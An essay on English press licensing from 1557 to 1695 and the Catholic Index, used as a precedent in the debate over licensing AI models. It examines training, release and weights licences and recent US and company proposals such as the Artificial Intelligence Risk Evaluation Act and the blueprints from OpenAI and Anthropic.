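# Early modern press licensing as a precedent for licensing AI models

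## What press licensing was and what licensing an AI model means

Press licensing was a legal requirement that an official, called the licenser, read and approve a manuscript before anyone printed it. English governments imposed it from the sixteenth century until 1695, with two gaps. A printer who printed a book without this approval broke the law, even if the book was harmless. Lawyers call this kind of rule prior restraint, which means a government ban or permission requirement that applies before publication, as opposed to punishment afterwards. The Catholic Church also used a different tool, the Index, a list of prohibited books that Pope Paul IV first issued for the whole Church in 1559 and that Rome abolished in 1966.

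Proposals to license AI models have revived debate about the old press rules. Under these proposals, a company would need government permission before it could train, release or export a given model. Opponents cite English press licensing as a warning, and supporters reply that AI differs too much from print for the warning to apply. To judge between them, it helps to know what was licensed in England and what would need a licence now, because "licensing" covers several quite different arrangements in both cases.

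### England, 1557 to 1695

In 1557 Mary I granted a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. The charter confined printing in England to the Company's members and to people who held a grant from the Crown. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (2008), a member who wanted to print a work had to get a licence from the Company's Wardens and enter the work in the Company's register, and the entry gave him the sole right to print it. This licence was a kind of property that kept rival printers from printing the same work. Press licensing, by contrast, means permission from a state or church official.

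Historians disagree about whether Mary also wanted the Company to police what people printed. In the charter's preamble she complained of seditious and heretical books, and Harry Ransom accepted this as her motive. Cyndia Clegg, John Feather and D. M. Loades see the charter as an ordinary grant to a trade. Later events seem to support the second view. Mary had to issue a fresh proclamation against heretical books only a year later. The Protestant Elizabeth I confirmed the charter in 1559 in almost the same terms, including the reference to Catholic doctrine, which would be odd if its main purpose had been to stop Protestant books. Elizabeth set up official licensing separately that year, through a church commission, but at first it barely operated. The register for 1557 to 1571 records about fifty official licences among some 1,600 entries.

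On 23 June 1586, the Star Chamber, a royal court made up of privy councillors and judges, tightened the system by decree. The jurist William Lambard had earlier proposed a licensing board of twelve, including lawyers, but Archbishop Whitgift persuaded the queen to leave licensing to him and the Bishop of London. According to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008), the decree also required every owner of a press to register it with the Company and barred anyone from setting up a press outside London, Oxford and Cambridge.

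A later Star Chamber decree, which Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* dates to 11 July 1637, went further. It divided books among licensers by subject, made entry in the Company's register compulsory and limited the number of master printers. Anyone who set up a press without authority faced the pillory and a whipping through London. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008) recounts that the decree lapsed when the Long Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in July 1641.

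That opened the first gap, in which journeymen started their own shops and pirated the Company's titles. In April 1643 the Stationers petitioned Parliament to restore order and offered to help suppress harmful books. The offer probably influenced Parliament, according to Deazley's *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (2008). On 14 June 1643 the two Houses banned the printing of any book unless a person appointed by either House had approved it and the printer had entered it in the Stationers' register (*An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, British History Online). Parliament had now taken over much of the work of the king's printing court, which it had abolished less than two years earlier.

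The restored monarchy treated the public acts of the civil war years as void, so Charles II needed a new licensing law. His Secretary of State told the Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped to cause the recent rebellion. Parliament passed the Licensing Act, now listed as the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, for a term of only two years. It followed the 1637 decree closely but set milder penalties.

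*Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) traces the Act's later renewals. Parliament extended it in 1664 and again in 1665, then let it lapse in 1679. Charles tried to cover part of the gap with a proclamation against unlicensed newsbooks in May 1680, and James II's Parliament revived the Act in 1685 for seven years. The last renewal was part of an omnibus law, *An Act for reviving continuing and explaining several Laws therein mentioned*, whose text is on British History Online. It is dated 13 February 1692, which is February 1693 by modern reckoning because the English year then began on 25 March. The law extended the rules on Smithfield cattle and tobacco planting for seven years, but extended the Licensing Act for one year and then until the end of the next session of Parliament. The Commons refused a further renewal, mostly because of complaints about the book trade, and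 the Act expired for good in May 1695. It had been in force for about 27 of the 33 years since 1662.

### Two licences in one statute

The Licensing Act imposed two controls, one of which applied to books. Its second section barred private persons from printing any book or pamphlet unless the proper licenser had approved the text, title, preface and dedication.

The other control applied to printers. Parliament ordered that the number of master printers fall to twenty as men died or gave up the trade, not counting the king's printers and those of the universities. After that, the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London would fill each vacancy. They also appointed the four master founders who were allowed to cast type. A master printer could keep two presses, or three if he had held high office in the Company, and he needed the Archbishop's or the Bishop's permission to run more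 for "some great and special occasion". One clause exempted a stationer, John Streater, by name from all these rules.

A government could license printers without reviewing what they print, or review every text while letting anyone own a press. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), a law article hostile to new statutes for new technologies, likewise lists the two controls as separate parts of the English system. But under the Act that Parliament passed in 1662, the licensing of printers served largely to enforce the licensing of books. Before using a press, a printer had to give a bond of £300 that he would print only licensed books, and a second conviction under the Act barred him from the trade for life.

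Some of the Act's rules required notification rather than a licence. Anyone who put up a press, let a cellar to a printer, or forged ironwork for a press had to tell the Company first or forfeit £5. The Company learned where the presses were, but this rule gave it no power to refuse. The difference between notifying the authorities and asking their permission also matters a good deal for AI.

### The Index

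The Index began with lists that universities and local inquisitions drew up after Luther's revolt. The theology faculty in Paris printed the first in 1544. According to De Bujanda's *Index of Prohibited Books*, an encyclopedia article by the historian who edited the surviving lists, the Roman Inquisition prepared the Index of 1559, which contained more than a thousand bans. A commission of the Council of Trent, a Catholic reforming council, revised it in 1564 and added ten general rules that governed Catholic censorship for centuries. By the count in Bridwell Library's *The Tridentine Index, 1564*, that edition banned everything by 610 authors, particular works by 69 more, and 297 anonymous titles, all without giving reasons.

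The basic difference is that the English Licensing Act made a new book illegal until somebody approved it, while the Index banned only books that somebody had condemned or that belonged to a class its general rules forbade, such as astrology. Its usual target was therefore a book that already had readers. Church courts enforced the list with church penalties, and it applied to Catholics in many countries, whereas a licenser's refusal applied only where the king's law did. The Church also required advance approval for new books, but under a separate rule. It even licensed some readers, since the rules of 1564 allowed a Catholic to read the Bible in a living language only with written permission from a bishop or inquisitor.

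The Index had no expiry date either. Copernicus was on it from 1616 to 1822, and by the end of the eighteenth century it held about four thousand writers and works. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Notification regarding the abolition of the Index of books* (1966) ended the list's force as church law on 14 June of that year but still described it as "morally binding". The cardinals then rejected requests to keep two related canons, one that banned certain kinds of book and one that punished offenders, and the Congregation's *Decree regarding canons 1399 and 2318 no longer in force* (1966) followed in November.

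### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large calculation. To train one, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through it, and software adjusts billions of numbers inside it to make it better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The final numbers are the model weights. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, together make up a working model. Although training is expensive, the weights are stored in a file that is cheap to copy, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

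A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) use the term more narrowly in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and detailed case for regulating such models. They mean highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon. They say "could" because they want some of the rules to apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous, and they concede that their definition is still too loose to write into law.

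What they suggest as a first marker is compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, which engineers usually count in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at about six times the number of weights times the number of word-pieces in the training text. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion word-pieces, that is

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

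A developer chooses both figures before training starts, so an official could apply a limit to a planned model as well as a finished one. But compute is a rough measure of danger. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that better data and methods can produce a leading model without more compute.

Developers let people use models in two main ways. In the first, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through a chatbot or an API, which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. The developer can then watch for misuse, refuse a customer, change the model or switch it off. In the second, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run what is called an open-weight model. They can also retrain it, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copies, and in this respect an open-weight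 release is much like selling a printed book. Access through a server has no close equivalent in print, since the printer would have to keep the book in the shop and take readers' questions about it.

### Four things people call licensing AI

"Licensing AI" can mean any of the following.

1. A developer licence: a company needs permission to build frontier models at all.
2. A training licence: a company needs permission for a particular training run before it begins.
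3. A release licence: a company needs permission to offer a particular finished model to users.
4. A weights restriction: the government forbids a company to publish a model's weights or send them abroad, or makes it ask first. The company may still be free to offer the model through its servers.

The phrase also has two uses unrelated to government permission. AI companies buy copyright licences from publishers to train on their books and articles, and developers attach licence terms to the weights they publish, setting out what users may do with them. Licensing is easy to confuse with copyright here because the English law covered both. The Licensing Act protected the Stationers' exclusive rights in their titles, and losing that protection led them to lobby for what became the first copyright statute, in 1710.

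Proposals often cover more than one item on the list. Anderljung and colleagues raise the option of licensing the deployment of frontier AI and "potentially the development". The first would be a release licence, and the second could be a training licence or a developer licence. They also discuss registration and reporting, where a company tells the regulator what it is doing but doesn't need approval to continue. That is closer to the £5 rule about new presses than to anything a licenser did.

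A developer licence is the kind of AI licence that resembles licensing a printer. Officials would judge the organisation, its security and its record, and could revoke its licence, much as the Archbishop chose the twenty master printers and the courts could bar them from the trade. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a printer mostly reproduced what other people had written, and England never required a licence to be an author. An AI developer makes what it distributes, so a developer licence covers the equivalent of both writer and printer.

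A release licence resembles a book licence. In both cases, an official examines a finished product, and the public gets it only if the official agrees.

The training licence is harder to match to a part of press licensing. No English licenser approved a book before its author wrote it, and an official deciding on a training run would have no model to examine, only a plan, an amount of compute and the company's own forecast. If the training licence has a counterpart at all, it is in the rules for printers rather than those for books. The closest provision in the Licensing Act is probably the special permission a master printer needed for an extra press, which also allowed the use of more equipment than the ordinary limit.

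Restrictions on weights are more like book licensing, because they govern the spread of copies, though how closely they resemble it depends on the drafting. If a company must submit each model and wait for approval before publishing its weights, the system is almost the same as the old licensing of books. A government list of named models that nobody may distribute would be more like the Index. A ban on exporting weights is meant to keep them in the country, whereas the old border controls were meant to keep dangerous texts out. In 1662 Parliament banned the import of English-language books printed overseas and made merchants land other foreign books at the port of London, where the bishops' agents could inspect them.

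## Who compares AI licensing with press licensing, and what they conclude

Writers on AI often mention the printing press, some to discuss the spread of knowledge after Gutenberg and others to discuss the fear that greets new inventions. Only a handful discuss the licensing of books or the other rules that governed printers, and not all of them conclude that governments should leave AI alone.

### Writers who draw on press controls

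Dickinson makes the most direct case from press history against new AI laws. He argues that people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Church at first praised printing as a "divine art", but turned to the Index and to approval of new books after Luther's followers began using presses. The English Crown liked presses for printing its own proclamations until its critics had them too. He sees the same sequence in later scares over novels, magazines and comic books. American comic book publishers adopted a censorship code in 1954 under threat of regulation. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to existing general law, such as fraud, contract and tort (the rules that let injured people sue). He thinks statutes written for AI would come too early, go out of date and favour the large companies that help to write them.

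The press fits this series badly. Dickinson borrows the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic, in which the public exaggerates a threat, but the rulers who feared printing were largely right about what it could do to them. Presses helped Protestants break the Catholic Church's hold on much of northern Europe. Modern readers side with the printers because they think Church and Crown deserved to be challenged, not because they think the danger was imaginary. So the case does little to show that fears of new technology are usually false, though it may be good evidence that rulers confuse danger to themselves with danger to everyone.

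Dickinson also reports that one argument for press licensing was that punishment after publication came too late, because copies were already in circulation by the time officials caught the printer. Supporters of AI licensing could make a similar argument for requiring approval before a company publishes model weights.

In *Understanding technology regulation through history*, Cinar (2025) interprets the history of English press regulation as a contest between interest groups. He finds four patterns between the arrival of the press in the 1470s and the copyright statute of 1710. The authorities supported printing until it threatened their interests. Regulation resulted from dealings between groups, including the state and the Stationers' Company. Once such groups had formed an alliance, only a disruptive outside shock corrected the results. Economic power mattered most in determining who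 influenced the rules.

Cinar draws two lessons from these patterns. A group needed both money and a direct stake in the technology to influence its regulation, and a wide range of groups had to take part if England was to avoid monopoly and censorship. These lessons are in tension. Ordinary readers and poor authors would have widened the range, but by Cinar's own account they had too little money to take part, so a government that wanted them involved would have had to bring them in itself.

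Cinar claims fairly little about AI. In the article he writes that its scale, speed and complexity have no direct historical parallel, and he declines to prescribe anything. He goes somewhat further in McGill University's press release *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), where he says that technology giants influence the governance of AI just as economic power shaped regulation in the past. His remedy is broad participation, which is compatible with licensing because a government could put outsiders on a licensing board.

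Newman (2025), in *The AI Attenuation Problem*, starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), an American case about state laws that limited how social media companies remove and rank posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice of its own when it hands that work to an AI tool. Newman replies that the press raised a similar problem because it separated the author of an idea from the person who copied and spread it, and that English law responded by requiring both names on the printed work. She thinks the framers of the US Constitution would probably have rejected the state laws, because dictating an editorial decision in advance is a return to the age of the licenser.

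Her conclusion concerns content moderation and assumes that people are involved in the decisions. She doesn't extend it to the release of AI models. The analogy is also weaker for AI, because printers printed what an author had written, while a chatbot's answer may have no author.

Tom Wheeler finds support for regulation in an even older rule, Pope Leo X's 1515 ban on publishing any book without the Church's approval. In *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (Brookings, 2024), Wheeler calls the order "ham-handed" but thinks Leo understood that he couldn't control presses scattered across Europe and so went after what they produced. He argues that governments likewise can't dictate the behaviour of thousands of AI models and should oversee the effects of AI through audits, transparency and new expert agencies. Leo's order is a strange example to choose because it was the equivalent of a release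 licence, whereas a ruler who regulated the effects of printing would have waited to see what a book did.

In *When Gatekeepers Panic*, the blogger amdatalakehouse compares the fight in France over Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century reference work, with the campaign against open-weight models. The essay argues that in both cases powerful institutions warn of danger and demand licences in order to protect their own place as intermediaries. That motive is inferred. It is a reason to check the warnings carefully, but people who stand to gain from a warning are sometimes right about the danger.

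### Writers who mean print or government in general

The best-known essay in this debate, Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), never mentions press licensing. It is a critical review of the proposals by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard, an AI researcher, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to make a model "safe" is to keep it from the public and offer a narrow service instead. But then the people inside a few companies keep the full model, and everyone who wants power has a reason to steal it, buy a way in or take over the licensing board, which would become "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Howard calls this a reversal of the Enlightenment, when societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote.

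Howard argues that licensing will do limited damage if progress in AI stalls, but that if AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing expect, shutting most people out of it will be intolerable. The argument is clever because it uses the supporters' own premise against them, but that premise also counts against open release, since publishing such powerful models gives them to people who want to do harm. Howard answers that most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use the same models to defend themselves. That may be true where defence is as easy as attack, as he thinks it often is in computer security, but it may not be true for a disease. He also thought in 2023 that society had plenty of time, and cited an estimate, which now looks badly overconfident, that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1%.

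Howard comes closest to discussing the history of press control when he quotes the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro. They list the printing press with the phonograph and early cinema as inventions that policymakers "were unlikely to do much to regulate and restrict". This is wrong about the press, which the Star Chamber regulated in England. The correct history would give Howard the precedent he lacks, but it would also complicate his argument, because much of the Enlightenment took place in countries whose governments still licensed books. Whatever harm licensing did, it evidently didn't prevent the Enlightenment.

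*Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026) is also about governments in general. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients against foreign internet regulators, wrote it in reply to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators get employee-like access to AI companies and that regulation eventually set the pace for all American frontier developers. Byrne replies that the state is likely the worst possible custodian of powerful technology for publishing and analysing data. He links to an article on the Stasi, the East German secret police, but English press licensers would have been a closer and milder example, since the Stasi's business was surveillance.

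Byrne holds that history can guide people about the abuse of government power but offers almost no guidance about the danger of AI, except that every apocalyptic prediction about a new technology has so far been wrong. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it.

### Three arguments from the press to AI

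These writers, and others who don't discuss print, provide the parts of three separate arguments. People often treat the three as one, but any of them can be wrong without the others being wrong.

The failure argument goes like this:

1. Press licensing did not keep forbidden books from English readers.
2. It failed because books were easy to copy, presses were easy to hide and readers still wanted the books.
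3. Model weights are even easier to copy, and people want them too.
4. So a model licence will not keep dangerous models from people who want them.

Howard supplies most of the third premise, and adds that people could also train their own models. He estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, cost perhaps $100 million, which he thought any of the world's two thousand largest companies could afford. He also expected volunteers to pool their home computers to train models.

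A defender of licensing can object in two ways. First, whether licensing failed depends on its purpose. It obviously failed if the purpose was to stop every copy, but it may still have made forbidden books scarcer, more expensive and later to arrive. With AI, a year's delay could be very useful if it gave people time to repair the software that a new model can attack. Second, the third premise covers weights that have already escaped. It has little bearing on a model that stays on its developer's servers, or one that nobody has trained yet.

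In the incumbents argument, licensing works well enough, but for the wrong people:

1. The Stationers' Company helped to enforce press licensing and gained protection from competitors.
2. It could do this because the government needed its help, and it had the money and the motive to shape the rules.
3. Governments need the expertise of the leading AI companies, which also have money and a motive.
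4. So a model licence will protect those companies from competitors.

Contemporaries of press licensing made the charge in the first premise. *Privilege and Property*, an essay collection, quotes Milton's complaint in *Areopagitica*, his 1644 attack on licensing, that "monopolizers in the trade of bookselling" had deceived Parliament. Cinar's findings support the second premise. For the third, critics point to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who asked Congress for an agency to license AI work above a certain scale. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objects that licences are inherently anti-competitive.

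The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the conclusion. A model licence would not give a company exclusive rights like those the Stationers held in their titles, so its advantage would come from the cost and delay that newcomers face. The size of that advantage depends on the fees, the threshold and the paperwork. The argument may also be too broad, because Dickinson makes the same complaint about technology statutes in general. A reader who accepts it fully has a reason to oppose most AI legislation, not only licensing.

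Howard says that licensing will fail and that it will concentrate power. Both can be true, because a rule can bind everybody who obeys the law without restraining the people it was meant for. Its main effect is then on honest competition.

The speech argument makes no prediction at all:

1. It is wrong for a government to require permission before people publish speech, even if the officials are competent and fair.
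2. AI models, or the things they produce, are speech.
3. So it is wrong to require permission before a company releases a model.

Here the history of the press illustrates the wrong, and licensing would still have been wrong if the Licensing Act had produced better results. The difficulty is the second premise, which people use for several different claims. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* treats AI systems as "made of speech" because they consist of words and numbers. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what the models produce is speech and not conduct. Byrne regards developers' writing of software as protected expression in America unless they intend a crime. These claims have different implications. If a chatbot's answers are speech, a government may have to leave them alone, but it doesn't follow that a company may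 send the model's weights abroad.

*AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that even the answers a system such as ChatGPT produces are not protected, because the AI has no rights and the text isn't a message from the developer or the user. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, grants that an AI is not human but thinks that restrictions on it can still raise serious constitutional problems, because they may affect human speakers and readers. That seems right as far as it goes, since a ban on a dead author's book wrongs the people who wanted to read it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless, a position a legislator can adopt without settling that question.

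### What the comparison has to get right

The results of press licensing support a conclusion about AI licensing only if the two are alike in the respect that produced those results. There are three possible similarities to check, and each matters most to a different argument.

The argument that licensing fails depends on what the official inspects and what a refusal can stop. Models look harder to review than books. A licenser could read the whole manuscript, and every reader of the printed book would get the same words. An official who tests a model sees only a sample of its behaviour, and the model will produce something new for the next person. People can also retrain an open-weight model after the test. Stopping an unlicensed model could be harder or easier than stopping an unlicensed book, depending on whether the official acts before training, before release or after the weights are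 public.

The argument that licensing protects incumbents depends mostly on incentives. The press licensers worked for bishops and ministers whose critics they were reading, so they had reasons unrelated to public safety to refuse a book. The Stationers gained whenever the law shut out a competitor. Anyone applying this precedent to AI has to show that officials would also gain by refusing licences, or that established companies would gain by helping them. Both claims are plausible, but neither is established just because the two systems are called licensing.

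The speech argument depends mainly on what kind of harm AI does. A book does harm through a reader, who has to be persuaded or instructed and then act, whereas a model might carry out more of the harmful act itself. Malo Bourgon conceded to Canadian legislators that some people always make a stir about new technologies, but he called powerful general-purpose AI "different in kind" because it could automate the process of automation (testimony on openparliament.ca). If he is right, the many mistaken scares listed in Dickinson's article are weaker evidence about AI than they would be about another new medium.

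Some differences between print and AI make the precedent look worse for licensing, though supporters sometimes treat any difference as a point in their favor. The licenser of 1662 had power over books, while an official who could refuse a general-purpose model would also affect medicine, business and scientific research. Nor does a difference in the kind of harm weaken the argument that licensing protects incumbents, since companies can capture a regulator even when its fears are entirely justified.

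England's experience shows that a government can build a licensing system with the help of the firms it regulates, and that the system can last for generations. But one country's experience can't show how often this happens, and a forecast about AI would need that information.

### Aircraft, drugs and nuclear power

Many people who favour licensing answer that print is the wrong comparison. Governments already require approval for new aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, and hardly anyone calls that censorship. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the proposal to copy the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. It defines approval regulation as a system in which the government grants a licence based partly or wholly on required experiments. Press licensers ran no experiments and relied on their own judgement, whereas a drug company can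 point to trial results when an official refuses approval.

But the drug model may not fit AI very well either. It works best when everyone knows what the product contains and what would count as harm. Carpenter and Ezell note that with AI, the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the harms, and the risks may spread from one place to another.

Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) puts the safety review of a new aircraft at five to nine years. An AI model that waited even one year would probably be out of date by the time it was released. The article also warns that officials could delay or reshape models for political reasons. It cites Anthropic's recent dispute with the US Department of War, which would have gone differently if the government could have held up all the company's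 commercial releases. This objection matters more than the delay because it questions the main assumption behind the aircraft comparison, that officials and users want the same thing. Passengers and aviation officials both want the plane to stay in the air, but a government may want things from an AI company that its users don't want, which would give the official at the safety agency a licenser's incentives.

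Anyone who compares AI with nuclear power assumes that the possible harm is so great that we must act before it happens, and that only a few trusted organisations should hold the dangerous material. Howard objects that Anderljung and colleagues write of the "proliferation" of models, a word people mostly use for nuclear weapons, when the usual words for copying software are "installing" and "sharing". He compares AI with pens and paper, which nobody fears will cause a catastrophe, so his own comparison assumes just as much in the other direction.

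Howard and Wheeler would both rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) rejects the choice between regulating models and regulating uses, and proposes laws that cover the large developers as organisations. A bank or an airline may be a better comparison for such laws than any product.

The nuclear comparison also involves some control of publishing. American atomic energy law restricts information as well as reactors and uranium, and it can keep a physicist from publishing sensitive research. A government that modelled its AI law on that part of the nuclear system would be deciding which scientific papers people may publish.

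## Approval before release: how books were reviewed and how models would be

### A manuscript under the Act of 1662

Under the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, a book's subject determined which official had to license it before it was printed. The Lord Chancellor and the chief judges licensed law books, the Secretaries of State licensed books on English history and affairs of state, and the Earl Marshal licensed books on heraldry. The Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London licensed books on divinity, medicine, philosophy and every other science or art. All of these officials could appoint deputies, so a bishop's chaplain might review a treatise on fevers. Oxford and Cambridge licensed most of what their own presses printed. According to Deazley, this list left some books with no obvious licenser, and in August 1663 the government gave those to Roger L'Estrange, its new Surveyor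 of the Press.

The printer submitted a handwritten copy of the complete book. If the licenser approved it, he signed a statement that it contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government, or "good life or good manners". He then returned the copy to the printer, who had to give it back after printing so that officials could file it. For a book in English, the licenser could ask for two copies and keep one to compare with the printed book, to guard against changes made without his knowledge. The licence, with the licenser's name, appeared at the front of the book.

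The Act set no fee and no deadline for a decision, and it didn't require the licenser to give reasons. It provided no appeal, though a rejected author could perhaps try a second licenser, because either the Archbishop or the Bishop could approve a book alone.

In April 1695 the House of Commons drew up its reasons for refusing to renew the Act. One was that the Act fixed no fee, so licensers could practise "great Oppression" and had done so. Another was the delay to imported books. A bishop had to send a learned man to the custom-house to inspect each shipment, but the Act set no time limit, so the books might sit there until the importer was ruined or the damp had rotted them. The members were arguing for the end of the law and gave no figures, so their reasons don't establish how much licensers usually charged or how long a manuscript usually waited.

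They also objected that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word. They gave the example of James II, the Catholic king who lost his throne in 1688. If he had kept it, his officials would have decided whether an attack on Catholicism was offensive.

The censors who worked on the Index could order corrections, an option the English Act didn't mention. The rules of 1564 permitted a book with a sound main subject once Catholic theologians had removed the bad passages. Rome suspended Copernicus's book in 1616 "until corrected", and in 1620 it published the changes, most of which made the motion of the earth sound like a hypothesis. Owners could write them in and keep the book. English licensers also struck out passages, as Milton complained, but they had no written procedure for it.

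Like a censor, an AI tester who asks a developer to add safeguards before release is ordering a correction, but a less reliable one. Deleting a sentence from a book removed it from later copies, whereas the knowledge usually remains in a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens, and retraining can make it accessible again.

### Licences for models

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues discussed a deployment licence that a developer would keep only while it met a set of safety standards. They doubted that this would be enough, because thieves could steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally and let paid testers try them well before the public can. So they also suggested a development licence, which might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. As precedents, they cited the special certificates that experimental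 aircraft need in the United States and the American rules for laboratories that hold dangerous germs and toxins. They thought that licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023 and would be justified only if the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and gentler rules looked inadequate.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes such a scheme in much more detail, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, with some lessons from drug approval. Any model that will need compute above a high threshold would go through four stages.

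1. Before training, the developer gives the regulator a description of the model, a timetable and a forecast of its abilities. The regulator checks the agreed safety and security measures and authorises the training.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, it sets out a list of requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
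4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card with the conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

This is far more intrusive than the Act of 1662, under which no licenser supervised an author while he wrote. But the developer would get a written list of the requirements the model must meet to pass, which authors never had.

*Certified Safe* supports its choice of aviation as a model by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than ten million flights a year. That figure makes certification look somewhat more effective than it was, because it leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people abroad in a type of aircraft the FAA had certified.

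The second stage is the hard part for AI. An aviation official can ask how much load a wing must bear, and engineers know how to find out. Nobody has a comparable list of questions for a general-purpose model. *Certified Safe* names writing such a list, and designing reliable experiments to answer each question, among the five main obstacles to the plan.

### What Congress and the companies have proposed

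American legislators have moved from licensing towards compulsory testing. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to register with an independent oversight agency. *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end* reports that Blumenthal hoped Congress would pass licensing rules for AI companies. Two years later the two senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would bar companies from releasing advanced AI systems, including open-weight ones, unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Companies would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

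Under the bill, a developer could do badly on every test and still release its system lawfully, as long as it had cooperated. The duty is therefore more like handing over a manuscript than getting it approved. But within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, so the bill may be a step towards a licence. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

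States have also been cautious. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS that covers events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

The companies then proposed two quite different plans within eight days. OpenAI went first, on 2 June 2026, with a blueprint that Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The most capable models would have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't stop the release. The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded, and decide for itself whether to release the model.

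Khan argues that an evaluator who can't withhold permission isn't really a gatekeeper. Khan thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most risks. They are weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit wouldn't undo an engineered epidemic. Khan also grants that OpenAI had a legitimate reason for the design, which avoids putting "a single government censor between a company and release".

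On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests, a power that OpenAI had left out. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, where that month's executive order relied on voluntary testing.

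The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is more cautious than the essay itself. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator. The framework gives legislators several options for the power to block releases.

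If they chose all its safeguards, the agency couldn't act on its own opinion that a model was dangerous. It would have to show one of these things:

- the developer had skipped a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified, or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or the evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

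The agency would then have to ask a court for a fine, a ban on further releases, or limits on a model already in use. A developer that had filed the required reports wouldn't need to wait for approval. This version is closer to a court injunction than to a press licence, although the menu of options also allows for an agency that can impose such penalties directly.

### Reviewing the company instead of the model

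Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as organisations. They think a rule based on the compute used in one training run suits the technology badly, because a company can improve its systems through later training or by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. They suggest applying the rules to companies whose total spending on AI research reaches a set level, for example a billion dollars a year. Officials would then examine how the company handles security, testing and internal use of models. They wouldn't have to approve each finished model, and a company couldn't escape the rules by splitting its work among several smaller companies.

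The weakness of inspecting companies rather than individual models is that a well-run company can still release a dangerous model. An inspector who checks that a developer has a sound testing process may never learn what the latest test found. Supporters could answer that the inspector will notice risks inside the company that a release licence would miss, including those from models the company never intends to sell.

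Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill of July 2026, combines elements of both approaches. It defines a frontier model by compute (more than 10²⁶ operations) but limits outside assessment to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess each company's safety framework, management and handling of risks.

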